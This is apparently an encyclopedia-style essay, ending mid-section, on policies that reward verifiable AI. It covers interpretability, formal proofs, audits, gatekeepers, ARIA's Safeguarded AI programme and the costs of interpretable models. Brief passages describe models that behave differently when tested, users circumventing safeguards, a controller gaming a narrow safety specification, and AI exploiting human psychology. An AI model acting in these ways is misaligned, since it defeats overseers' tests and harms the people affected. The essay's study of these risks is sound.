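# Policies that reward verifiable AI systems with market access, contracts or legal protection

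## What it means to reward verifiable AI

Rewarding verifiable AI means giving a commercial or legal advantage to AI systems whose important properties an outsider can check. The advantage might be a government contract, lighter liability, permission to sell in a regulated market, or a place in a treaty. These proposals respond to the opacity of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose internal workings even their developers cannot fully explain. Researchers also build verifiable architectures, whose structure lets an outsider check stated properties without relying only on tests of behaviour, but a developer who chooses one usually gives something up. The policy question is whether a reward can compensate for that loss.

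### Why the leading models are opaque

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when a bank's program rejects a form because the date of birth is missing, somebody can find the line responsible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers of general-purpose AI instead collect very large amounts of text, images or other data and run a training procedure over it. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the procedure adjusts the model's "weights", the strengths of the connections between its many simple processing units. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its staff design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviours that emerge from it.

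Having a model's weights helps less than one might expect. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he heads, looked inside language models and found a few individual units that stood for recognisable words or ideas. Most units responded to a mix of unrelated ones, because a network can store more concepts than it has units by overlapping them. Using a technique for separating the overlaps, the researchers identified over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more. In 2025, he bet that interpretability, the degree to which people can explain a model's outputs from its internal parts, would become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers still often cannot trace how a particular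 input leads to a particular output.

Developers mostly test their models from outside, by setting them tasks and hiring people to provoke failures. These tests find problems, but they cannot put a limit on what the testers missed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated one of its models over several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. The paper also describes a case where testing works well. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But this holds only while conditions stay the same, and other motorists may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. General-purpose models are harder still to test because some now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in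 each.

### Four things that "verifiable" can mean

People use "verifiable" for at least four different properties, and a system can have one without the others. One example is a bank's loan model that reads an applicant's credit record and predicts whether the applicant will fall 90 days behind on payments within two years. The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the main consumer credit score in the United States, released data for this task, with 23 facts about each of about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home.

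The bank's model is *open to inspection* if outsiders may examine it, including its weights, training data and test records. Most credit scores are not, because the calculation is proprietary. This property concerns only access, so a model can have it and still be opaque, as frontier models with published weights are. If the bank published every weight of a large neural network, a rejected applicant still couldn't tell from them why the bank had turned them down.

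A model is *interpretable* if a person can follow how its output comes from its parts. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) built such a model for loans using the FICO data. It sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, such as past delinquency or length of credit history, calculates a probability of default from each group, and combines the ten into a final figure. A loan officer can see the whole calculation on a screen. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the screen shows that delinquency and length of credit history contributed most. It also shows which entries in the record were responsible.

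On this data, clarity did not reduce accuracy. The model was right about 73.8% of the cases held back for testing, against 73.1% for the best neural network and 73.2% for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Those gaps are much smaller than the variation between test rounds, so the result is better described as a tie than a win. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a much simpler entry in the same FICO competition that used only two rules with three conditions each and still reached 72%.

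We should not expect the same of frontier models. A credit record is a short table whose columns a banker already understands, and general-purpose models have no such starting point. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that training language models with far fewer connections, so that people can follow the remaining ones, makes the models easier to interpret but less capable.

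A model is *formally proved* when a machine has checked a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. Lending offers a natural specification, called monotonicity: the estimated risk must never fall when a risk factor rises and everything else stays the same. Write $f$ for the estimated risk, $x_{\alpha}$ for the risk factors and $x_{\neg\alpha}$ for all the other facts. Then the requirement is

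$$f(x_{\alpha}, x_{\neg\alpha}) \leq f(x'_{\alpha}, x_{\neg\alpha}) \quad \text{whenever } x_{\alpha} \leq x'_{\alpha}.$$

Testing the model on past applicants is not enough to verify it. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) points out that the check has to cover every possible input, because the model may still violate the requirement on inputs that fall between the samples.

How hard the proof is depends on the design. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) covers arbitrary networks of ReLU units, a common type that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Deciding whether such a network is monotonic is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out violations in every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

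Chen and colleagues' model is a small example of a verifiable architecture, because the property is built in and no search is needed. One of the 23 facts it uses is an outside risk estimate, on which a higher number means a safer applicant. The model adds 0.782 points of risk if the number is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595 if it is below 76 and another 0.768 if it is below 81, and then subtracts 1.094 for every applicant. An applicant at 33 gets all four additions, for a total of 1.799 points. An applicant at 72 gets only the last two, for a total of 0.269. The training procedure may not make any of the four additions negative, and the same restriction applies to the weights that combine the ten groups. A better estimate can therefore never raise the risk score. This argument is short enough to check by hand, and it covers future applicants too.

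A proof does not require an interpretable model. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) certifies ordinary networks after training. It turns the question of whether a network is monotonic into an optimisation problem that a solver can decide, and if the network fails, the method retrains it with a heavier penalty until it passes. The finished network is provably monotonic but no easier to interpret. A proof also does not require the model to be public. Under the scheme in *FairProof* (2024), a model's owner computes a fairness certificate for one person's case, and that person can verify it while the weights stay secret. All such proofs cover only the property specified. The monotonic model of Chen and colleagues, for example, is still wrong about one applicant in four. Research on guaranteed safe AI aims to extend proof from narrow properties like monotonicity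 to a system's effects on the world.

Finally, a model may undergo a *process audit*, in which an outsider checks the developer's controls, records and procedures. At the bank, the auditor would ask who approved the model, whether staff tested it on recent applicants, whether anybody acts on complaints, and whether the model in use is the one that passed the tests. The auditor can answer these questions without learning why the model refused any applicant.

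In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine the leading AI companies in depth. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, since many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. The auditors could also see model internals, which makes the proposal broader than a process audit, but they would judge the company's claims and practices. The proposal has four levels of assurance, of which the lowest corresponds to the best current practice and the two highest are not yet feasible.

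Anyone designing a reward needs to know which of these properties an opaque frontier model can acquire without changing. Its developer can publish the weights and let auditors in, but cannot at present make the model interpretable in the way the loan model is, or prove much about its behaviour. A policy that promises to reward "verifiable" AI but accepts an audit report rewards audits. That may well be worth having, but it gives developers no reason to build a different kind of model.

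### Selection by policy

All these proposals rely on selection by policy. A rule changes which designs earn money or permission, and developers respond by building more of those designs, without having to be told which to use.

Without such a rule, competition tends to discourage caution. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. The company also bears the cost of the delay but receives only part of the benefit, because many of the harms fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

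Lending offers a modest example of selection. Lenders have a legal duty to explain why they refused a loan, and Amodei cites mortgage assessment as a case where opacity is a legal obstacle to using modern AI. Banks have traditionally relied on hand-built scores that break down into parts. The FICO score, for example, gives 35% of the weight to payment history, 30% to amounts owed, and the rest to three smaller categories. Equifax and Wells Fargo have both developed explainable models for lending, whereas marketing and trading, where no such duty applies, have not needed them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the law, since banks have other reasons to like simple scores.

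The same market also shows how literally companies take a rule. The law requires lenders to give reasons, but not to use a model whose reasons anybody can trace. Chen and colleagues say that most lenders get by with a proprietary model and a minimally acceptable explanation. They give the example of a customer who reads in one notice that low credit usage is excellent and in another that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. The customer can't tell from these notices whether to borrow more or less.

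A ban is a blunter instrument. It removes opaque systems whether or not anything can replace them. In lending that might cost little, if the FICO results hold elsewhere. For frontier models there is no interpretable substitute of similar ability, and Amodei argued that it was not even clear what a law requiring internal inspection should ask companies to do. A reward leaves the opaque systems on sale and lets verifiable ones gain ground as they improve. The price of this gentleness is that if they do not improve, nothing happens. (The line between the two can blur: a condition of sale that no system can meet is a ban in practice.)

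Research subsidies act earlier, before there is a system to buy or use. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends grants, prizes and research tax credits for work on interpretability. This funding may eventually make interpretable models better or cheaper, but it doesn't change a bank's choice between two existing models. The memo also lists tax credits for firms that adopt interpretable AI, and advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product that does not yet exist at a stated price if it meets a stated specification. Both count as rewards because they pay for a system that somebody will use.

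Companies that adopt a voluntary standard bear the cost themselves. Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about how effective voluntary measures are in the long run. Amodei hopes that companies will compete on interpretability anyway, since customers in some industries will pay for explanations. Companies need no further incentive where customers do pay. Elsewhere, a standard is unlikely to change much until a purchaser, insurer or regulator rewards companies for meeting it.

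### The levers and the test they must pass

Governments can reward verifiable AI in four main ways. The simplest is for public agencies to prefer verifiable systems when they award contracts. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that agencies count a lack of understanding of a system's inner workings as part of its cost, but concedes that they would need a ranking of interpretability, which is hard to define at present.

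Liability and insurance influence developers by changing what accidents cost them. A legislature can create a safe harbour, which shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions, and an insurer can offer cheaper cover on similar terms. Current law gives developers little guidance because harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices.

Conditions on market access go further, because they bar a developer from selling a system for a given use, such as lending, without evidence that it has a given property. Dalrymple and colleagues favour such a rule for dangerous systems, which would require developers to demonstrate the safety of any system above some threshold of risk or capability.

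Treaties would apply the idea between states, with each state allowing only AI systems that the others can inspect. This is appealing because a government may hesitate to slow its own developers if it suspects that other countries will not slow theirs.

Each of these policies works only if the advantage it offers outweighs what a developer gives up in capability, money and time by choosing a verifiable design over the best opaque one, and only if opaque systems can't get the same advantage. A bank with data like FICO's gives up almost no accuracy, so even a small preference could persuade it to choose a verifiable model. The developer of a general-purpose model would probably give up far more, and a preference in a few government contracts may not come close to making up for it.

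The condition that opaque systems not receive the same reward is easier to overlook, because a larger budget does not help meet it. If a bank can earn the preference with an opaque model and a well-kept audit file, its rival with an interpretable model earns only the same preference, and the opaque model keeps any lead it had before the policy.

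## Choosing what must be verifiable and what counts as proof

A rule that rewards a bank for using a "verifiable" model has to specify which property to verify and what evidence is sufficient. This is easy for monotonicity, which takes one line to state and one page to prove. But most of what people fear from AI involves events in the world, such as a blackout or an epidemic, which a statement about a model's inputs and outputs does not capture.

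### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that aim at proofs about such events. These approaches have three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions change its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which changes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification provided the world behaves as the model describes. The result is a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof that a certain harm never happens or an upper limit on its probability.

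The AI system itself can remain opaque, which allows the use of a gatekeeper, a component that lets an action through only if there is proof that the action meets the specification. The action can come from anything, including a frontier model that nobody understands.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Weakest levels | Middle levels | Strongest levels |
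|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none. 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people have made. 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they simplify physics soundly. 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 0: none. 1: a pool of human judges. 2: plain language that an opaque AI system interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties. 4: logical formulas in which neural networks stand for some human concepts. 5: AI-written parts that humans have audited | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties. 7: everything people might want in every context |
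| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none. 1–2: improvised or standardised tests. 3–5: automated tests that vary the inputs, at level 5 with a view of internal states | 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has missed so far. 9: a sound ceiling on the probability of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The usual pre-release tests of frontier models fall in the lower half of the scale. One system may also mix levels, with a strict physical model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

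The scales are rough, but they help anyone drafting a rule to set a condition that a developer can meet or fail, such as "level 9 verification against a level 3 world model". "Provably safe" is not such a condition until somebody specifies what the proof is about.

### A grid controller, worked through

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes balancing an electricity grid as one of its uses. It is the founding plan of a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. A toy version shows what each part contains. Suppose a small grid has some spare generating units, and every morning an AI controller decides how many to sell to a neighbouring grid for the day. Each sale earns money but leaves a smaller reserve against breakdowns.

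The world model describes how the reserve changes. In this example, each hour the reserve falls by one unit with probability 0.1 and otherwise rises by one as engineers finish repairs. If it reaches zero, there is a blackout. A real model would cover lines, weather, storage and demand, and state the conditions under which it applies. It would be at level 3 if engineers had audited all of it.

The specification is a ceiling on the probability of a blackout. Write $k$ for the number of spare units left after the morning's sale. Then the requirement is

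$$\Pr(\text{blackout within 24 hours} \mid k) \leq \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

This is a level 3 specification, a hand-written rule for one limited property. Dalrymple suggests refining it to count only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. A blackout that a storm would have caused anyway would then not count against the controller.

The verifier needs a certificate. One of the kinds that Dalrymple lists is a barrier certificate, which works like a danger score. The score $V$ is never negative, it is at least 1 in a blackout, and on average it does not rise from one hour to the next. A score that starts at 0.01 under these rules can reach 1 in at most one case out of a hundred, since otherwise its average would have risen. The starting score is therefore a ceiling on the probability of a blackout. In the toy grid, $V(k) = (1/9)^k$ meets all the conditions. Losing a unit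 multiplies the score by nine and gaining one divides it by nine, so the average after an hour is

$$0.1 \cdot 9\,V(k) + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac{1}{9}\,V(k) = V(k).$$

With six spare units the probability is at most 1 in 531,441, which meets the specification, but with five the limit rises to 1 in 59,049, which is too high. A gatekeeper would therefore let the controller sell units until six remain and block any further sale, at any price. The score took some thought to find, but anyone can check it in one line.

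A real grid controlled by a neural network would be too complicated for anyone to write the score by hand. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan for the ARIA programme, Ammann proposes training a neural network to serve as the certificate and checking it with a small, trusted program.

A grid also cannot switch its controller off when a proof fails, so Dalrymple's plan includes a backup controller that takes over if the main one fails its check. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees over a wider range of conditions. A monitor compares incoming readings with the world model and would raise an alarm if, for example, three units broke down within an hour, which the toy model rules out.

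### Hardware that runs only proved code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to extend this discipline from single controllers to most of the world's powerful hardware. They build on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1998. Code of this kind comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. They would add hardware that operates only when given such a proof. A graphics processor would check the proof before running a program, and a DNA synthesiser would check one before making a sequence.

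The proposal relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, yet a checker for MetaMath, a formal system that can express most of mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. AI systems could therefore write the programs and the proofs, while people kept control of the specification and the checker. A correct checker would reject any supposed proof of a false theorem, no matter how capable the AI that wrote it.

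Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs in use will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. A network would discover a useful algorithm during training, then either a language model would rewrite the algorithm as ordinary code or interpretability tools would extract it from the network's weights. They expect no loss of performance, because they think the advantage of neural networks lies in learning algorithms rather than running them.

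If that is right, AI systems could be made verifiable with almost no loss of capability. But the evidence they cite comes from basic tasks, such as filling in values between known data points, where older methods can beat neural networks. They also concede that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can turn its own black-box knowledge into code, which might be too late.

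They call this the only path to controllable AI, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. But the proof of a true property may be far too long for anyone to find, and even a short proof would apply only to a formal description of the system, which may differ from the system itself.

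Tegmark and Omohundro cite as a policy model the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a drug is safe before they sell it. In their version, hardware would enforce the requirement.

### Objections and replies

Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names two critiques as the most substantive: an essay by Andrew Dickson on the limits of formal verification and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds is himself a contributor to the field who maintained a software testing and verification program that around a million developers use.

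His main objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the model fits the real world. In the toy grid, for example, if a heatwave doubles the hourly chance of losing a unit to 0.2, the ceiling with six spare units rises from 1 in 531,441 to 1 in 4,096. The original proof still passes its check, but it assumes a failure rate that is wrong for that day.

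Dickson read the approach as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this is a misreading, since the specification may allow a stated probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the calculation should include uncertainty about the world model. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong in each of $n$ steps, a system proven to meet its specification under that model will meet it in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

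If the grid model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any given hour, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 417 over 24 hours that the guarantee does not apply. That is far more than the 1 in 100,000 that the proof was supposed to secure. To keep the total below 1 in 100,000, the hourly chance of error would have to be less than about 1 in 2.4 million. Somebody has to estimate that hourly chance by watching real grids, because no proof can supply it.

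Defenders also point out that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down, so a regulator can dispute them. That is a real advantage, but the assumptions may still be false, and some fields are much further from a usable model than others. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to make only sequences proven safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds answers that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much easier, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no theory of disease, but it gives no protection against pathogens that nobody has listed.

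A specification can leave out a harm even when the world model is accurate. If the grid's specification defines a blackout as the loss of the whole network, a controller can satisfy it by cutting off one town whenever the reserve runs low. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is a serious difficulty. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for it. Specifying harm is even harder for a chatbot, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person receiving it.

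They reply that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the system should do. A specification for a whole system is sometimes easier to write than one for its parts. For example, engineers can require that a car not hit pedestrians without first defining mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

Human behaviour is probably the hardest thing to model. Ammann presents guaranteed safe AI as a way to use systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. One reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a model of psychology that reliably covers what people might do. The reader also asked how much economically valuable work would be left if the answer is to limit AI to tasks where safety can be proved.

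Dalrymple and colleagues answer the modelling question by letting the world model treat people as unpredictable, so that the verifier can prove safety for every way they might behave. But the wider the range of behaviour, the fewer actions anybody can prove safe. A grid controller would lose little, because its operators have a limited number of switches to press, whereas an AI that gives political advice might have almost no advice left that could be proved safe. The reader's other question, about the share of valuable work, matters most for a reward policy and is still open.

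Large networks are also hard to verify simply because of their size. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the task, but he thinks it would make the conclusions irrelevant. The defenders mostly avoid this problem by proposing to verify the model's output, a different network trained to be easy to verify, or ordinary code that replaces the network.

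Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of verified code but doubts that it will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, people would still use opaque systems for some work, with all their risks. His position seems stronger for now. Nobody would have trained large language models if programmers could have written the equivalent by hand, and Tegmark and Omohundro's method for extracting the code is still mostly a hope.

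The two sides come closest on software security. Another reader of the post called it "risible" to expect proofs of non-trivial safety properties, but a third, who thought most of the agenda impractical, made an exception for securing software. The exception makes sense because people designed the computers on which a program runs, so much of the world model already exists as a technical manual.

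### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59m programme was meant to test these ideas in practice. Dalrymple's 2024 plan aimed to show that a gatekeeper could make frontier AI safe to use in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. It set aside £18m for a single non-profit to develop the machine learning. The non-profit would have tried, at least in simulation, to train a controller that had proven safety bounds and still outperformed uncertified controllers.

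The plan also included a theory of how gatekeepers would spread. Dalrymple modelled the leading AI powers as players in a game, each deciding whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He concluded that they could rationally agree to this if the transition took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI during that time. He estimated that these figures were currently perceived to be 30 years and 3%, and hoped a successful programme would change that perception to 13 years and 6%.

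The five per cent bar is low because the players would all have given up the unconstrained alternative. A reward policy leaves that alternative available, so a company will not switch from its opaque model to a design worth five per cent as much unless the reward makes up nearly all the difference.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to soon gain many of the capabilities that the £18m would have paid for. Applications were about to close, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team.

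ARIA then also cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems such as grids. The call was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI to users than a general chat interface. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had by then disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the revised plan in May 2026. It states that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and it moves the £18m to software tools that let AI agents write formal proofs at scale. The programme now concentrates on verified artefacts, which are AI outputs, such as programs or control policies, that come with a checkable proof. It starts with cybersecurity, where there is a good precedent. In an earlier American military research programme, formally proven software, including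 the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. But larger software took disproportionately more work to prove, and Ammann hopes that AI will change this.

Since 4 September 2026, ARIA has been accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Each proof must come with a clear threat model (a statement of what an attacker can do), and a separate team will attack each finished system.

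The programme provides little evidence about whether gatekeepers work, because ARIA cancelled the phase that would have trained the certified controller. It provides better evidence about timing. The original plan needed governments and developers to hold back the most capable systems while the safer workflow matured, and they did not. A reward policy requires less restraint but has the same timing problem, because a verifiable design that takes five years to match today's opaque models will have to compete with the opaque models available by then.

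### Rewarding the architecture or the artefact

ARIA's shift from gatekeepers to artefacts matters for policy because a proof about an artefact covers only that artefact, regardless of who or what wrote it. Suppose a bank asks an opaque frontier model to write a loan-scoring program. The program comes with a proof of monotonicity, which an independent checker accepts. The bank can trust that proof as much as one written by a human mathematician. The model's developer can now sell programs that come with proofs, even though the model itself is as opaque as before.

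A reward for verified artefacts therefore goes to whoever can produce proofs most cheaply, and that could easily be the maker of an opaque model. ARIA is counting on something like this. It will release its tools openly, and Dalrymple expects frontier companies to train their next models on them. The extent to which this happens depends on how often AI systems succeed in writing such proofs and what each proof costs. The reward may make software much safer, but it gives verifiable architectures no advantage and could increase the lead of opaque models by adding to their makers' revenue.

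Whether it is enough to verify what an AI system produces depends on where the harm would come from. A firewall can do damage only by what it blocks or lets through, and a proof can cover that, so a government buying firewalls can ask for verified ones and ignore what wrote them. A frontier model can also do damage by answering questions, persuading people or acting on its own, and no proof about the programs it has written covers any of that. A government that wants AI advisers it can inspect has to reward systems whose architecture allows inspection.

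Systems with gatekeepers are an intermediate case. The model that proposes actions is opaque, but no action takes effect without a proof, so an outsider can check certain properties from the system's structure. The system as a whole is therefore a verifiable architecture, although its most capable part is not verifiable. A rule that rewards such a system should specify what happens if the developer also sells the same model without the gatekeeper. Otherwise the developer may earn the reward with one careful product and leave the rest of its business unchanged.

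One weakness of rewarding artefacts is that the outcome depends on who writes the specification. An opaque model that supplies the program, the specification and the proof might prove only that a firewall never crashes, when the buyer wanted it to keep intruders out. Ammann notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The buyer should therefore write both, or pay someone independent to review them.

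### Safety cases

For most systems, no single piece of evidence will be enough. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases to contain numbers, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Once developers have to state numbers, society can limit how often accidents of a given size may happen.

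For the toy grid, the case's top claim would be that blackouts happen on fewer than one day in 100,000. The barrier certificate supports this claim only to the extent that the world model is accurate. Maintenance records would have to support the hourly failure rate, and trials would have to show that the monitor notices unusual conditions and that the backup controller takes over in time.

Trials of the complete system could not replace the proof. If a system passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. To support a blackout rate below 1 in 100,000 days, the grid would have to run for about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a blackout. Simulation would be faster, but it is itself a world model and may be wrong in the same way.

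If the main controller and the backup fail independently, each on at most one day in 1,000, then both fail on at most one day in a million. But a heatwave or a shared software fault could disable both at once, making joint failures more frequent than that. A reviewer has to look for such hidden connections, so judging a safety case takes expertise. It also takes some suspicion, because the author is usually the company that wants to sell the system.

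### Ranking the evidence

The ranking below goes by how much each kind of evidence can establish about the AI system itself.

1. A formal proof can support a rule about any property that somebody can write down exactly, such as monotonicity in a loan model or the impossibility of logging in to a server without a password. Because it covers every input within its assumptions, it can justify the largest rewards. The rule has to name the specification, the world model (if there is one) and the checker.

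2. A mechanistic explanation is what an interpretable model provides, and it can support a right to reasons. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish between using such explanations to diagnose a system's trustworthiness, to improve it and to guarantee it, and only the guarantee would amount to proof. A rule that demanded a complete explanation would for now exclude every frontier model.

3. A safety case can support permission to use one system for one purpose under stated conditions. It suits systems for which nobody can prove everything that matters. Its place in the ranking is an average, because a case with a proof at its centre may be stronger than a partial explanation, while a case made up entirely of tests is hardly better than the tests.

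4. A behavioural test can support a rule that disqualifies systems which fail it, or a claim about failure rates where conditions are stable. A pass means much less. Dalrymple observes that a test covers a finite set of prompts, while users go on to combine the model with other software in ways that no test set anticipates. Like a good audit report, a pass is also open to opaque models.

5. A process audit can support duties on the developer, such as keeping records or acting on complaints. It establishes the least about the system, yet the other four depend on it, because somebody has to confirm that the system in use is the one with the proof, the explanation or the test results. Ammann treats this as an open problem for proofs in particular. A customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot see what is running at the other end, and the cryptographic methods that might settle the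 matter still need work.

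## Measuring what verifiability costs in capability, money and time

A process audit takes staff time but doesn't change the model. Building a model that outsiders can check usually costs more, and researchers often express the added cost as a compute penalty, the number of times as much computation a verifiable design needs to match an ordinary one. A penalty of 2 doubles the cost of training. The penalties measured so far range from almost none, for tables like the credit records, to about 1,000 for the most thoroughly interpretable language models. Nearly all the figures for language models come from the models' own designers.

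"Matching" usually means reaching the same loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Loss is convenient because it falls smoothly with more training, but two models with equal loss may perform differently on particular tasks, such as mathematics.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each unit connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI removed most of these connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights (connection strengths) and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

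The researchers trained the models on Python code. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 small tasks, such as predicting whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they disabled as much of the model as they could while keeping its answers accurate, and called what was left a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss.

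The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared and another records which kind. A later step finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list, using the average of an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake they had not yet seen is good evidence that the researchers' explanation was right.

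The researchers chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each still took about a day of work. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. The running cost may be the bigger commercial problem, because a developer pays it for every answer. An answer that costs one cent to compute on an ordinary model would cost between one and ten dollars on a sparse one.

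Better engineering could remove some of this penalty. For example, many units currently stop working during training. But some of it comes from the way chips work. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, a common AI chip, the circuits for this task perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered weights don't form solid blocks, so a program has to either feed the fast circuits mostly zeros or use the slow ones. According to an appendix to the paper, even a purpose-built chip could not close the gap, because it would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately.

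The researchers therefore call such models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review of the field, still lists this limit and the extra compute as unsolved. The researchers hope instead to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, and study them to learn what to look for in larger ones. They have also begun to train sparse models that imitate an ordinary model's computation layer by layer, which might one day help to explain a narrow but important behaviour such as deception. Either result would help people inspect opaque models but would not give them an interpretable model that could compete with those models.

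In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule was right, this would undo most of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else would undo very little.

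In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the surviving weights passed this test reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. (A conference abstract on this work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% and 5–9%, which match the results of a looser test on a single new piece of text.) Sparsity helps, but even in the better model about 85% of the surviving weights had no short explanation that reliably passed, so a developer who accepted a hundredfold penalty would still not have a fully explained model.

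### Language models built to be interpretable

Cheaper designs leave more of the model unexplained. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary dense weights but restricts the signals that pass between them. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information from one word to another, and blocks that process the information at each word. In the paper's ParityTransformer, each processing block receives only a short list of active features, drawn from a very large fixed catalogue, so an inspector who reads the list has seen everything the block used. Storing such a catalogue at every layer would normally take too much memory, so the model calculates each feature from its catalogue number when needed.

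The interpretable model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) was trained on 20 billion tokens, or word fragments. An ordinary model of the same size reached about the same loss after 3 billion, so the interpretable model needed about 6.7 times as much text. It also took 1.2 to 1.6 times as long per token, depending on its configuration. Together, these figures imply that its training took about 8 to 11 times as long. Mack and colleagues estimate 8 to 14 times.

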